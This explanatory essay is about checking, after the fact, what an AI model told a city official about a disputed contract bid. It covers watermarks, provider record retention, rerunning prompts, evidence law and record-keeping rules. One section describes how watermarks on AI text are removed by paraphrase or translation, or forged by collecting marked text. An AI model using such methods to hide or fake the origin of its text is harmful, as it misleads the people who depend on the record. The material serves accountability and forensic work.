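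| SynthID-Text in the open-weight tests, 200 tokens | 39% | 98% | 38% |
| SynthID-Text in the open-weight tests, 400 tokens | 56–59% | 98% | About 30% |

A watermark is strong evidence in every row, but its absence can mean very little, or nothing if the contractor uses OpenAI's models and never switched the watermark on. Google's published detector allows for this uncertainty by classifying text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain.

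Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem when an organisation checks everything. If the city tested 1,000 memos that staff had written without AI, it could expect about ten false alarms. The rate also applies only to text with no watermark at all. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for text that a person wrote and a model then edited, and many city memos are probably written that way.

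### Removing and forging the mark

Removing a watermark helps someone who wants to hide the use of AI, such as a manager who presents a model's reasoning as the staff's own. An officer who claims that a model recommended A would want to keep the watermark.

Published tests show that a watermark usually survives light editing if enough of the original words remain. Paraphrasing by a second model weakens it substantially, and translation removes it. According to Rijo, OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. The arithmetic of green lists helps explain this drop. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random in the 200-token passage, the average z falls from 4.2 to about 2.4 when each list depends on one preceding token, and to about 1.0 when it depends on four. Making each list depend on more tokens hides the key's pattern better from outsiders but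 makes the watermark more fragile.

Some researchers have proved more generally that, under certain assumptions, someone who can produce rewrites and judge their quality can eventually remove any watermark that doesn't harm the text. A particular removal tool may still not work. Nemecek and colleagues describe one that collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

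Forgery is the greater danger for the mayor, because a forged mark could make invented advice look genuine. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) explains why the usual error rates don't measure this risk. Existing schemes guarantee that a detector will rarely flag text from someone who has had no contact with the key or anything made with it. But a forger can collect marked text and may be able to submit drafts to the detector. The 1% in OpenAI's figures is the rate at which honest, unmarked text is flagged, so it doesn't measure how often a determined forger would succeed.

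### Watermarks that recover the original

Lin and colleagues published a design in February 2026 that addresses forgery. It uses a robust digital signature, which remains valid for text close to something the signer signed but not for text far from everything they signed. The researchers build this signature by combining an ordinary one with a hash that lets the checking software tell whether two texts are close. The provider's software then hides the signature in the wording of the model's response.

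The design makes three promises, each of which holds except with negligible probability:

- **Robustness.** If someone makes only small changes to a marked response, the detector still accepts it.
- **Unforgeability.** If the detector accepts a text, that text is close to a response the person actually received from the model.
- **Recoverability.** The detector can reproduce the passage of the original response that the text came from.

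Unforgeability alone wouldn't protect the manager. The officer's memo differs from the genuine answer by one letter, so it counts as close and the detector would accept it. Lin and colleagues designed it this way because the watermark would not survive editing if the detector rejected every change.

A recoverable watermark would expose the officer, because the manager could run the altered memo through the detector and read the original passage, which contains the sentence "I recommend bid B." No watermark in commercial use can recover the original text. But the recovered passage may be slightly shorter than the text being checked, so it could leave out a recommendation in the last few words. The manager would then need to look for the recommendation elsewhere in the answer, or the contractor could tell the model to put it near the top.

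The proof covers substitutions, in which one symbol replaces another in the same position, such as changing "B" to "A". It doesn't cover insertions or deletions that shift the later text, such as adding a sentence in the middle. The officer could still copy out a single section, since the detector looks for text that approximately matches part of a response.

The researchers describe one version with a secret key and another with a public key. With the public-key version, the manager, bidder B and the mayor could each run the detector but could not forge a mark. No large provider is known to use either version. The paper proves mathematically that the design works, but a provider would still have to show that it works at a reasonable cost in answers of ordinary length.

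### Choosing what counts as the model's text

Song and Shahabi's earlier theory of ideal attribution, from December 2025, treats their ledger of prompts and responses as the standard of truth. Their ideal mechanism is a rule that takes the ledger and a piece of text and returns yes or no for whether the text belongs to the provider. The same ledger and text always give the same answer, so the rule has no error rate.

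A watermark is "faithful" in their sense if its detector gives the same answer as the ideal rule, except with negligible probability, even when an adversary can query the model and the detector as often as they like. If the two disagree, either the detector has missed text that the rule flags because somebody removed the mark, or it has flagged text that the rule doesn't and so falsely attributed it to the provider.

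How many edits an ideal mechanism tolerates depends on the rule:

| Rule | The genuine answer | The answer with "B" changed to "A" | A paragraph copied exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact passages only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Close matches allowed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The exact rule is clearly better for the city because it would reject the altered memo as a whole but still recognise the paragraphs the officer left alone. A publisher looking for lightly edited AI text would prefer the rule that allows close matches. Current providers have in effect chosen something like this second rule for everyone, without stating precisely how close a match must be.

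The theory also allows the rule to depend on the prompt. In principle, the city could choose a rule under which a sentence the officer dictated would not be attributed to the model. That would be very hard to achieve with a detector that works only from the finished text, because the text doesn't include the prompt.

Ideal attribution is a way to specify and compare watermarks, not a watermark a provider could deploy. Song and Shahabi show that one existing theoretical construction meets their definition for a toy language model that produces random bits, then examine how much of the guarantee holds for real models. They also conjectured that a watermark could resist forgery even by people who know the detector's inner workings. The design by Lin and colleagues, from a paper Song and Shahabi co-wrote ten weeks later, achieves this for substitutions.

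### Testing the officer's memo

If the manager could run the officer's memo through a watermark detector, the result would help check only some of the claims in "The AI recommends A".

| Question about the memo | A detector in use today | A detector with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Did this provider's model help to write the text? | Probably, if it finds a mark in a long enough passage | Yes, if it recovers a passage |
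| Did the model write "A"? | No answer | Yes or no, if the recovered passage includes the verdict |
| Which version of the model was it? | No answer, unless each version has its own key | The same |
| What were the prompt, the documents and the time? | No answer | No answer |
| Did other runs favour B? | No answer | No answer |

The manager would have to test the model's text separately from the officer's own writing, because unmarked words weaken the signal. If 200 marked tokens, 130 of them green, sit among 600 tokens of the officer's prose, the expected total is 430 green out of 800. z then falls from 4.2 to about 2.1, which is below the 1% threshold even though all of the model's text is still there.

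A positive result would at least rule out the simplest fraud, in which the officer typed the whole answer without consulting a model. It would also help the officer if a manager falsely claimed that the officer had invented the text, though the officer would still need other evidence to show whether the model had said "B" or "A".

Watermarks are better suited to a dispute like TRAX's with the Army, where the exact wording of the findings matters less than whether a model had any part in them. If the board had used a watermarked model and pasted several paragraphs of its output into the findings, a detector might find the mark years later, even if nobody had kept the chat.

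## Checking a disputed report after the fact

Suppose the city has awarded the road contract to A, bidder B has complained, and the only evidence of the model's advice is a screenshot in the manager's email that ends "I recommend bid A." There is no receipt to check, and a watermark detector couldn't tell whether the last letter was originally a "B". An investigator can still trace the screenshot to the session, but must act quickly because software deletes many of the records on a fixed schedule.

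### From the screenshot to the session

The investigator should first tell the officer, the manager and the contractor in writing to keep every relevant chat, log and device, and to switch off automatic deletion. The search then has five steps.

| Step | What it can prove | How someone could fake it | When the evidence disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the whole session from the officer | What the officer asked, and what surrounded the quoted line | Edit the page or file before sending it | When the officer deletes the chat |
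| Open the session in the original account | The service still holds this conversation | Dictate the answer to the model, or hide an instruction in the account's settings | When the officer deletes the chat |
| Compare a share link with a data export | Two copies agree, and no discarded answers are missing | Send a link to a look-alike website, or edit the export | When the officer deletes the link or the chat |
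| Ask the provider for its records | What the provider received and sent | Only someone with access to the provider's systems could | Often within 30 days of deletion |
| Examine the device | Somebody visited the chat's address at a certain time | Reset the clock or plant files | After about 90 days for Chrome's browsing history, or when the user clears it |

For the second step, the officer should log in on the investigator's computer, because edits to the page in the officer's browser won't appear there. The session would show a typed request such as "Reply with exactly this sentence". It might not show the same request if the officer put it in the account's custom instructions, which a chatbot applies to every conversation. The investigator should therefore also check the settings and any saved memories, although the officer may have changed them since the session.

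Many chatbots let users edit a question or ask for a new answer. ChatGPT then shows arrows and a count such as "2/3", and the investigator can click through the discarded answers. A share link usually shows only one path through the conversation and leaves out the custom instructions. ChatGPT's data export has included the abandoned paths, along with times and the model's name, so it is better evidence of selective reporting within a single chat. The investigator should request and download the export personally, because the officer could edit a file before emailing it, and then hash it at once.

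There may be no share link in the city's case, because the officer used the contractor's tool. The history page on the officer's screen comes from the contractor's database, and the contractor could have changed it, so the investigator also needs the provider's record of the same request. If the provider sent "B" and the history page shows "A", the investigator should ask the contractor to explain the difference.

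The device is most useful for finding sessions that nobody mentioned. Twenty new chats in the browser history on the afternoon of the award would suggest that the officer kept asking, though the history would not show the answers. An empty history is weak evidence that there were no other sessions, because the officer may have used a personal phone. The investigator will probably need consent or a court order to search that phone.

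### How long providers keep chats

Under policies published in 2025, OpenAI removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days and normally kept API requests for up to 30 days. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, but for no more than 72 hours if the user had switched off activity saving. Anthropic removed deleted Claude chats within 30 days, though it could keep data for up to five years if a consumer allowed it to train models on their chats. Some business customers arrange for the provider to keep nothing. Companies revise these terms often, so an investigator needs the ones that applied on the day of the chat.

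A court can interrupt these deletion schedules. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where users had asked for deletion. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most software customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with a no-retention agreement. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI then returned to its usual deletion schedule but kept some data from April to September under restricted access.

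A chat that somebody deleted in July 2025 may therefore still exist, but one deleted a year later probably doesn't. Bidder B is unlikely to persuade a court to preserve millions of people's chats over a road contract. A request that names one account and one week is much easier to grant, but it has to arrive before the deletion date. In a US civil case, the quickest way to get the text is usually through the account holder, whom the court can order to produce it.

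### Running the question again

If no record survives, the investigator can ask the same model the same question many times, each in a fresh chat. Suppose 100 runs all recommend B. If the model's true rate of recommending A were *p*, the chance of seeing no A would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so the investigator can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same limit.

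| Runs, none recommending A | 95% upper bound on the rate of A | Chance of getting A at least once in 20 tries, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

A hundred runs without an A make the officer's report doubtful but don't disprove it. Suppose the manager was 90% sure beforehand that the officer had asked once and reported the answer honestly. If the model recommends A 3% of the time, an honest officer would have had a 3% chance of seeing it, while one determined to favour A would report it every time. The manager's confidence should fall to 0.9 × 0.03 / (0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1), or about 21%. If the officer instead asked 20 times and reported selectively, they had a much better chance of getting a genuine A, so the runs would be only weak evidence against the screenshot's authenticity.

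The opposite result is also weak evidence. If 60 of the 100 runs recommend A, the report is believable, but an officer who invented the answer could have guessed that the model would often recommend A. Reruns also can't confirm the wording of a long quotation, because the model would almost never repeat a genuine answer of that length word for word.

These figures apply only if the test reproduces the original conditions.

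| What must match | Where to look | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The contractor's log, the export or the provider's bill | A name such as "latest" now points to a newer version |
| System prompt | The contractor's dated configuration files | The contractor has edited the prompt and kept no old copy |
| Documents | The original bids, and the text that the tool extracted from them | The tool now extracts or shortens files differently |
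| Memory and earlier messages | The full chat and the account's saved memories | The officer has since added or deleted memories |
| Search results | Pages that the tool saved, or a web archive | A live search finds this month's pages |
| Settings and order of the bids | The contractor's code and logs | The tool now lists bid B first |

If the system prompt is missing, the investigator can test several plausible ones. If none of them ever produces A, the officer's account looks less credible. If one often produces A, the investigator has found a possible explanation and should look for evidence that the contractor used that prompt. The investigator should write down the prompts and the number of runs before starting, to avoid adjusting the prompt until the answer fits a theory, as the officer may have done.

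The test is harder if the model has been retired. A cloud host may still offer the dated version after the provider has dropped it from its own service, and anyone can rerun an open-weight model if a copy of the weights survives. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to run them for investigators. If the original version can't be run, the investigator can test the versions released just before and after it, much as the doctors in the bromide case tried version 3.5. A similar answer would support the report, but the 3% limit would apply only to the version tested.

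If the model is open-weight and the full prompt is available, the investigator can also feed the answer in the screenshot to the model and record the probability of each token, given everything before it. If two pages of reasons favour B and the model gives the final "A" a probability of one in 100,000, somebody probably changed the letter. One moderately unlikely word would not mean much, since a long answer usually contains a few by chance.

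### Checking a summary against the answer

Once the investigator has the original answer, the next job is to compare it with what the officer told the manager. Suppose the answer ended: "I recommend bid A if the city can accept a later start. The bids are close, and I could not verify A's guarantee. Splitting the work would also be reasonable." The officer's summary, "The AI recommends A", contains no false word, but it has lost three things that could have changed the decision:

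- the condition that the city can accept a later start
- the model's uncertainty about the guarantee and about how far apart the bids were
- the alternative of splitting the work

The investigator can list each recommendation in the answer with its conditions, expressions of doubt and alternatives, then mark which of these the summary kept. The list should also include words the officer added, such as "strongly". Two people should do this separately, preferably without knowing which bidder complained. An omission matters if a manager who knew the missing fact might reasonably have acted differently. Leaving out the later start is therefore serious only if the date matters, for instance because the road has to open by April.

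Sometimes the prompt keeps the model from expressing doubts. Techdirt, a technology news site, describes how officials screened grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities by pasting short descriptions into ChatGPT and asking whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The prompt required an answer of under 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No". An official who reported "ChatGPT said yes" would have quoted the model accurately, but the format left almost no room to say that the link was slight. A checker who compared the report with the answer without reading the prompt would miss this.

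No published study appears to have measured how faithfully people pass on a model's advice. The nearest evidence is about models summarising scientific research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries from ten models in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing an overly broad generalisation as summaries written by people. This finding may not apply to bid comparisons, and newer models may do better. But if the manager asks a chatbot to shorten the officer's two pages for the mayor, somebody should check that the shorter version still includes the conditions.

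### Authenticity in a US court

Bidder B may eventually have to put this evidence before a judge. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low bar for authenticity. A party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims. The officer could probably meet this by testifying, "I took this screenshot of the answer", though the jury would be free to disbelieve it. Other rules suit digital records better:

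- Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a result by describing the system that produced it and showing that the system is accurate. The contractor's engineer could explain how the tool logs each answer.
- Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify such a record in writing, so the engineer might not have to testify.
- Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for copied data. An examiner could certify that the copy of the officer's phone has the same hash as the original data.

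A perfect copy of a phone would include any forged screenshot on it. A certificate for the contractor's log would not settle whether the log is reliable. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity and leaves the other side free to argue that the information is unreliable.

The evidence a party needs depends on what it wants to prove. If bidder B wants to show that the model recommended B and the officer reported A, an authentic record of the model's answer is enough, whether or not the model was right. If the city offers the answer as proof that A really was the better bid, it is using the model as a kind of expert, and the court needs some reason to trust the model's judgement.

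Proposed Rule 707 deals with this second use. It would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the same opinion from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show, among other things, that the output rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. According to Furman, the latest draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence. Under the draft's notes, judges should also consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

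Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The public could comment on the first version from August 2025 to February 2026. The advisory committee revised it in May but did not send it forward. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records that its parent committee returned the proposal for more study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October on whether the rule was needed. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

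The committee has also looked at Rule 901(b)(9), whose wording mixes authenticity with reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* cites a warning, from an October 2025 memo, that abolishing the rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

A witness may be able to repeat a model's advice in court with no record of it. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Bellin would extend the hearsay rule, which generally keeps witnesses from repeating what other people told them, to statements by AI. The rule's exceptions would then help judges decide which statements to admit. Furman thinks hearsay law probably doesn't fit AI statements, because its remedy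 is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a model.

Even Bellin's rule might not exclude the city officer's sentence, because hearsay law covers statements that a party offers to prove that what they say is true. The manager could say that the sentence only explains why the city chose A. Bidder B might have a stronger objection under Rule 1002, which generally requires the original when a party wants to prove what a document says. But if the original is lost and the party offering the evidence did not destroy it in bad faith, Rule 1004 allows other evidence of its contents.

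### Ontario's draft rules

*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft Ontario rules from a committee chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers. When a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, the court could require the party to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to show that the result is valid and reliable. If the court finds that a party offered material without disclosing that AI generated it, the court would presume the material inadmissible.

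Parties would not have to disclose prompts automatically, since these can reveal a lawyer's strategy, but a judge could refuse to admit the evidence without them. Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with colleagues', or to compare the worker's lack of productivity, which assumes the worker is unproductive. A purchasing officer who asked "Why is bid A better value?" would likewise have assumed the answer, and would have to show the question or risk losing the AI's response as evidence.

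The Toronto Lawyers' Association objected to an earlier draft, arguing that judges could already apply existing law to such cases, according to Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes*. The committee then heavily amended the rules and sent them to the province's attorney general. Lauwers expected the revised text to appear in November 2026.

### Invented testimony in New Mexico

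In September 2026, the New Mexico Supreme Court held the lawyer Stephen Aarons in contempt over an appeal brief containing testimony that nobody had given. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that Aarons was appealing a client's murder conviction. He told the justices that he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting a "bulletproof summary". *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), drawing on the written order, reports that the brief cited four nonexistent witnesses, attributed false testimony to three other people, and misrepresented two of the court's own decisions. The court fined Aarons $5,000 and referred him to a disciplinary board.

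Neither account mentions anyone examining the session record. The only published evidence of ChatGPT's role is what Aarons told the court. The justices could find him in contempt without settling what that role was, because he admitted signing the brief without checking it, and a lawyer is responsible for a filing no matter who drafted it.

Nothing suggests that Aarons lied about using ChatGPT. But a lawyer in his position has a reason to blame the software, because trusting a chatbot is less serious than inventing witnesses on purpose. A court that wanted to judge how much he was at fault would therefore need the chat. It could show whether he asked for a neutral summary or for testimony that would help his client, whether some of the errors were already in the computer-generated transcript, and whether ChatGPT had warned him to check the result.

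404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* describes a Texas lawsuit in which an expert publicly exposed the ChatGPT prompts behind his report. The manufacturer 3M had hired him after an explosion in Houston killed three people, and he used ChatGPT to write significant parts of the report. He had requested its conclusion in advance, asking in one prompt for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault". Without the prompts, the report would have read like an expert's conclusion.

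### Genuine answers dismissed as fake

Conversely, a manager who ignored the model's advice to choose B may claim that the officer's genuine screenshot is forged. Lawyers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a liar gains from people's general distrust of evidence. Making the claim takes no effort, but to rebut it the officer may have to find a chat that the tool deleted months ago.

US judges have some ways to resist unsupported claims that evidence was faked. Furman cites a 2019 appeal, *United States v. Peterson*, in which the court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily a text message can be faked, because nobody had linked it to the messages in the case. In a 2021 New York case, a judge overturned a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel had argued, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

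The advisory committee has also drafted a rule for alleged deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which it is holding in reserve. A party who called an item an AI fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it did, the other side would have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual. The manager could not start an inquiry just by pointing out that fakes are common.

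The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so the ordinary rules would apply if the manager accused the officer of editing a web page by hand, even though that is the easiest way to fake a chat. The committee saw no need for the new rule yet, partly because few judges had dealt with the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) puts the number at 15 of 931 judges surveyed, or 1.6%. Courts still can't assume that claims of forgery are false. In Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts*, a judge named Presser describes AI-generated chains of threatening texts as a growing problem in family cases.

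The investigator should ask the manager exactly what they claim is fake, since each answer calls for a different check. If the manager says the chat never happened, the provider's records or the officer's browser history could show otherwise. If the manager says the officer changed the wording, the manager and the officer can open the session together on a third person's computer. Rerunning the prompt helps less, because even if the model recommends B in 97 runs out of 100, an officer inventing an answer might have chosen B because it was likely.

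If the record is gone, the city can apply reasoning similar to Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure in its own inquiry. Under that rule, a court may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party who had a duty to keep them and destroyed them to deprive the other side of them. If the manager controlled the tool's history and ignored the instruction to stop deletion, the missing chat should count against the manager's denial, not against the officer.

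## Writing rules that require proof

If the record of the officer's session is gone by the time bidder B complains, the officer may not have broken any law, because few rules require officials to keep such records. Several recent laws deal with AI output, but most impose duties other than the record-keeping that would help B.

| Duty | What it tells the mayor | Main existing rules | Would it expose an officer who changed "B" to "A"? |
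|---|---|---|---|
| Marking text as AI-made | A model probably helped to write the memo | Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | No |
| Keeping logs | When someone used the system, and perhaps what it answered | The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems; some public-records rules | Only if the log includes the answer |
| Proving what a model said | This model gave this answer to this question | Apparently no general rule in the EU or the US | Yes |

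### Marking under Article 50

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required the output of generative AI systems to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave companies until 2 December to make systems already on the market comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes an exception for systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. Breaking the rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

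Under the Act, a "provider" is any company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, even if the system runs on another company's model. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that businesses may have a provider's duties if they build a vendor's model into their own branded product. If the city were in the EU, the contractor would probably be responsible for marking its tool's answers. It could rely on a watermark that the model already applies, but it would still be responsible for the result.

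The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, describes how to comply. The Code is voluntary, and according to the amending regulation, signing such a code does not create a presumption that a company complies with the law. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), national regulators will mainly consult separate guidelines that the Commission published on 20 July.

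| Technique | Status in the final Code | What it means for the officer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Required in file formats that can hold it | A PDF needs it, but text pasted into an email does not |
| Watermark | Required, except in very short text | The answer needs one if it is longer than 200 tokens |
| Fingerprinting or logging | Optional | The contractor can choose to do neither |

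The metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and the software must sign and time-stamp it. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says only C2PA's technology meets these criteria. The Code encourages companies to add the system's name, their own name and the time, and allows them to add the model version. It neither requires nor encourages them to include the user's question.

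A log could have helped the mayor more, because the contractor could have looked up the officer's memo in it. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that the first draft required fingerprinting and internal logging "where necessary", while the final Code makes both optional. A company that keeps a log must limit it to outputs, let users control what it stores, and delete the entries once they have served their purpose. The Code also states that it creates no general commitment to retain prompts. With a log limited in this way, the contractor could check whether the model wrote "I recommend bid A", but not whether the officer had told it to write exactly that.

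The Code does require one kind of evidence that others can check. Anyone who submits text to a company's detector must be able to download the result as a signed file containing a hash of the text, an identifier for the detector and the time. A journalist with access could later prove that the detector had found a mark in the memo. But a watermark usually survives a one-letter change, so the journalist could get a genuine signed result for a memo in which the officer had changed "B" to "A".

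Article 50 also requires organisations to label AI-written text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that this duty applies when no person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control. Barnes & Thornburg lists public administration among the topics covered and says that a grammar check doesn't count as review. The city would need to label the model's comparison of the bids if it published the comparison unread, but could leave the label off if the manager reviewed it properly and the city took responsibility for it. Readers might then never learn that a model had compared the bids.

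California's AI Transparency Act took effect the same week as Article 50, but according to Barnes & Thornburg it covers only images, video and audio. It applies to publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users, and the penalty is $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The law could help if the officer faked a screenshot with a popular image generator, because its maker would have to mark the picture. It wouldn't help if the officer edited the web page by hand.

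### Logging duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to systems that it classifies as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The company that supplies the system must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for organisations that use the system. In both cases, the duty covers only logs under the organisation's control.

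In July, the EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws regulate. It cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national regulators. Systems on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

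The road contract would fall outside these rules even in the EU. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists uses such as screening job applicants, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, scoring people's credit and helping judges apply the law, but not comparing companies' bids. A system for awarding a road contract worth millions would therefore not need logs, although one for shortlisting engineers for the roads department would.

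Even for a listed use, the log might not show what the model said. Article 12 requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and monitoring it in use. For most systems it doesn't specifically mention prompts or answers. A contractor could record that the officer ran a comparison at 14:38, leave out the recommendation, and argue that it had complied.

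Police work has the strictest rules. For remote biometric identification, such as searching stored video for a suspect's face, the log must include at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data, if the search led to a match
- the people who verified the result

When police search stored material, they must also document each use in the case file and report on their use every year. Regulators can ask to see the documentation, except for sensitive operational data. For a targeted search for a suspect, police must generally request approval beforehand or within 48 hours, from either a court or an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review.

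A city could copy most of this list but would have to change the third item. If an investigator tried five photographs before one matched, the log would record five uses but would need to include only the photograph that matched. Under a similar rule for the road contract, the log would record that the officer asked 20 times but would need to include only the answer the officer wanted.

### Public records in the United States

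US public-records law covers much more of what officials do, but the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* tells federal agencies that using AI does not in itself create a federal record. GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the memo to 21 August. A record is information that an agency makes or receives while doing public business and keeps, or should keep, for its value as evidence or information. The memo tells agencies to consider, among other things, whether they relied on the material in a decision, circulated it, or brought it into their own systems.

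If the city's officer worked for a federal agency, the memo would probably apply to the 20 runs like this:

| Material | Likely status |
|---|---|
| The answer for A that the officer saved and sent to the manager | A record |
| The 18 unused answers for B | Not records |
| A log of all 20 runs that nobody has opened | Not a record |
| The same log after an investigator captures and uses it | A record |

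The memo gives "AI research results that are never used" as an example of material that is likely not a record. An agency could easily put the 18 answers in that group, though a lawyer for bidder B could object that the officer acted on the answers by deciding to hide them.

The agency might not have to keep the answer for A for long either. Agencies may destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, as soon as the later record exists. If the two-page answer counted as intermediary, the agency could delete it once the officer had written the briefing. An answer that stays on ChatGPT or Claude may never become a record, because the agency has not necessarily "received" it until someone captures it in an agency system and uses it officially.

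Agencies can choose to keep more. The memo suggests an agency could require staff who handle freedom-of-information requests to save the prompts they use to search for documents, in case they have to describe the search in a sworn statement. A contracting office that expects losing bidders to protest has an equally good reason to save its prompts.

Some public bodies have stricter rules. Department of the Army (2025) guidance makes the owners of AI systems responsible for capturing and managing the records those systems generate, including users' prompts. King County, in Washington state, treats prompts and results as public records if they relate to county business, and decides how long to keep them by their content and function. Under a rule like this, all 20 answers would be public records. OrangeSlices AI's *Navigating the Future of Federal Recordkeeping* proposes that federal agencies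 keep full logs of chatbot sessions, including the context. All three approaches would preserve more of the exchange, but keeping a record does not prove that nobody has edited it.

### Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history

In March 2025, the UK government released ChatGPT sessions from the account of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Someone had earlier requested his complete export. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025) to that request explains that an export contains a readable chat history, a data file with metadata, and any attachments. Kyle's account mixed personal and official chats, and freedom of information law covered only the official ones. The department estimated that converting the data file and picking out the official material would exceed its legal cost limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. It refused the request but suggested asking for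 a plain-text copy of the official chats.

Somebody did so the same day, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's second *Response* (2025) came a month later. It contains seven questions and their answers, on subjects ranging from which podcasts would suit Kyle to how to explain antimatter. It gives no times, settings or model version. Kyle asked twice what digital inclusion was and got two differently worded answers. A reader can't tell whether he asked again a minute or a month later, or whether the same version of the model answered both times.

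The release is useful evidence of how a minister used a chatbot, but readers have to trust that the department copied the chats accurately and correctly separated official ones from personal ones. The missing data file would have been the most useful part to an investigator. If Kyle had used a separate work account, the department would not have had to sort the chats, and the full export might have cost less than £600.

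### A draft rule for a city

None of these rules would let the mayor check that "the AI recommends A" is a fair report. A city could fill the gap by requiring an attestation, a signed statement about how an output was produced that a third party can check. The rule might read:

1. **Trigger.** This rule applies when anyone working for the city asks an AI model to assess, compare, rank or recommend options in a decision that commits more than $100,000 or changes a person's legal rights. It applies even if the final report doesn't mention the model.
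2. **Plan.** Before seeing the options, the department writes down the question, the model version and the number of runs.
3. **Record.** The city's tool logs every run before displaying the answer, and the city keeps each session record. Staff may ask extra questions if they log them and give a reason.
4. **Signatures.** The provider signs each answer if it offers signatures. The contractor signs a record of what its tool received, changed and passed on. The officer signs a list of all runs on any account or device, and the manager signs the reasons for the decision.
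5. **Checking.** The manager and the mayor receive the full answers and a count of the recommendations. The city's auditor may open every session record. Each bidder may check that the model received its own bid in full. After the award, anyone may see the plan, the count and the answers, without confidential details.
6. **Retention.** The city keeps the records for as long as it keeps the rest of the decision file, and until any dispute ends.
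7. **Missing records.** Without a record, nobody may give the model's advice as a reason for the decision. A person who has not seen the advice must assess the options again. If someone destroyed the record deliberately, the city presumes that it contradicted the report.
8. **Emergencies.** An official may act before completing these steps if a delay would endanger people or property. The official must then save the session, sign the list of runs and explain the emergency within 48 hours.

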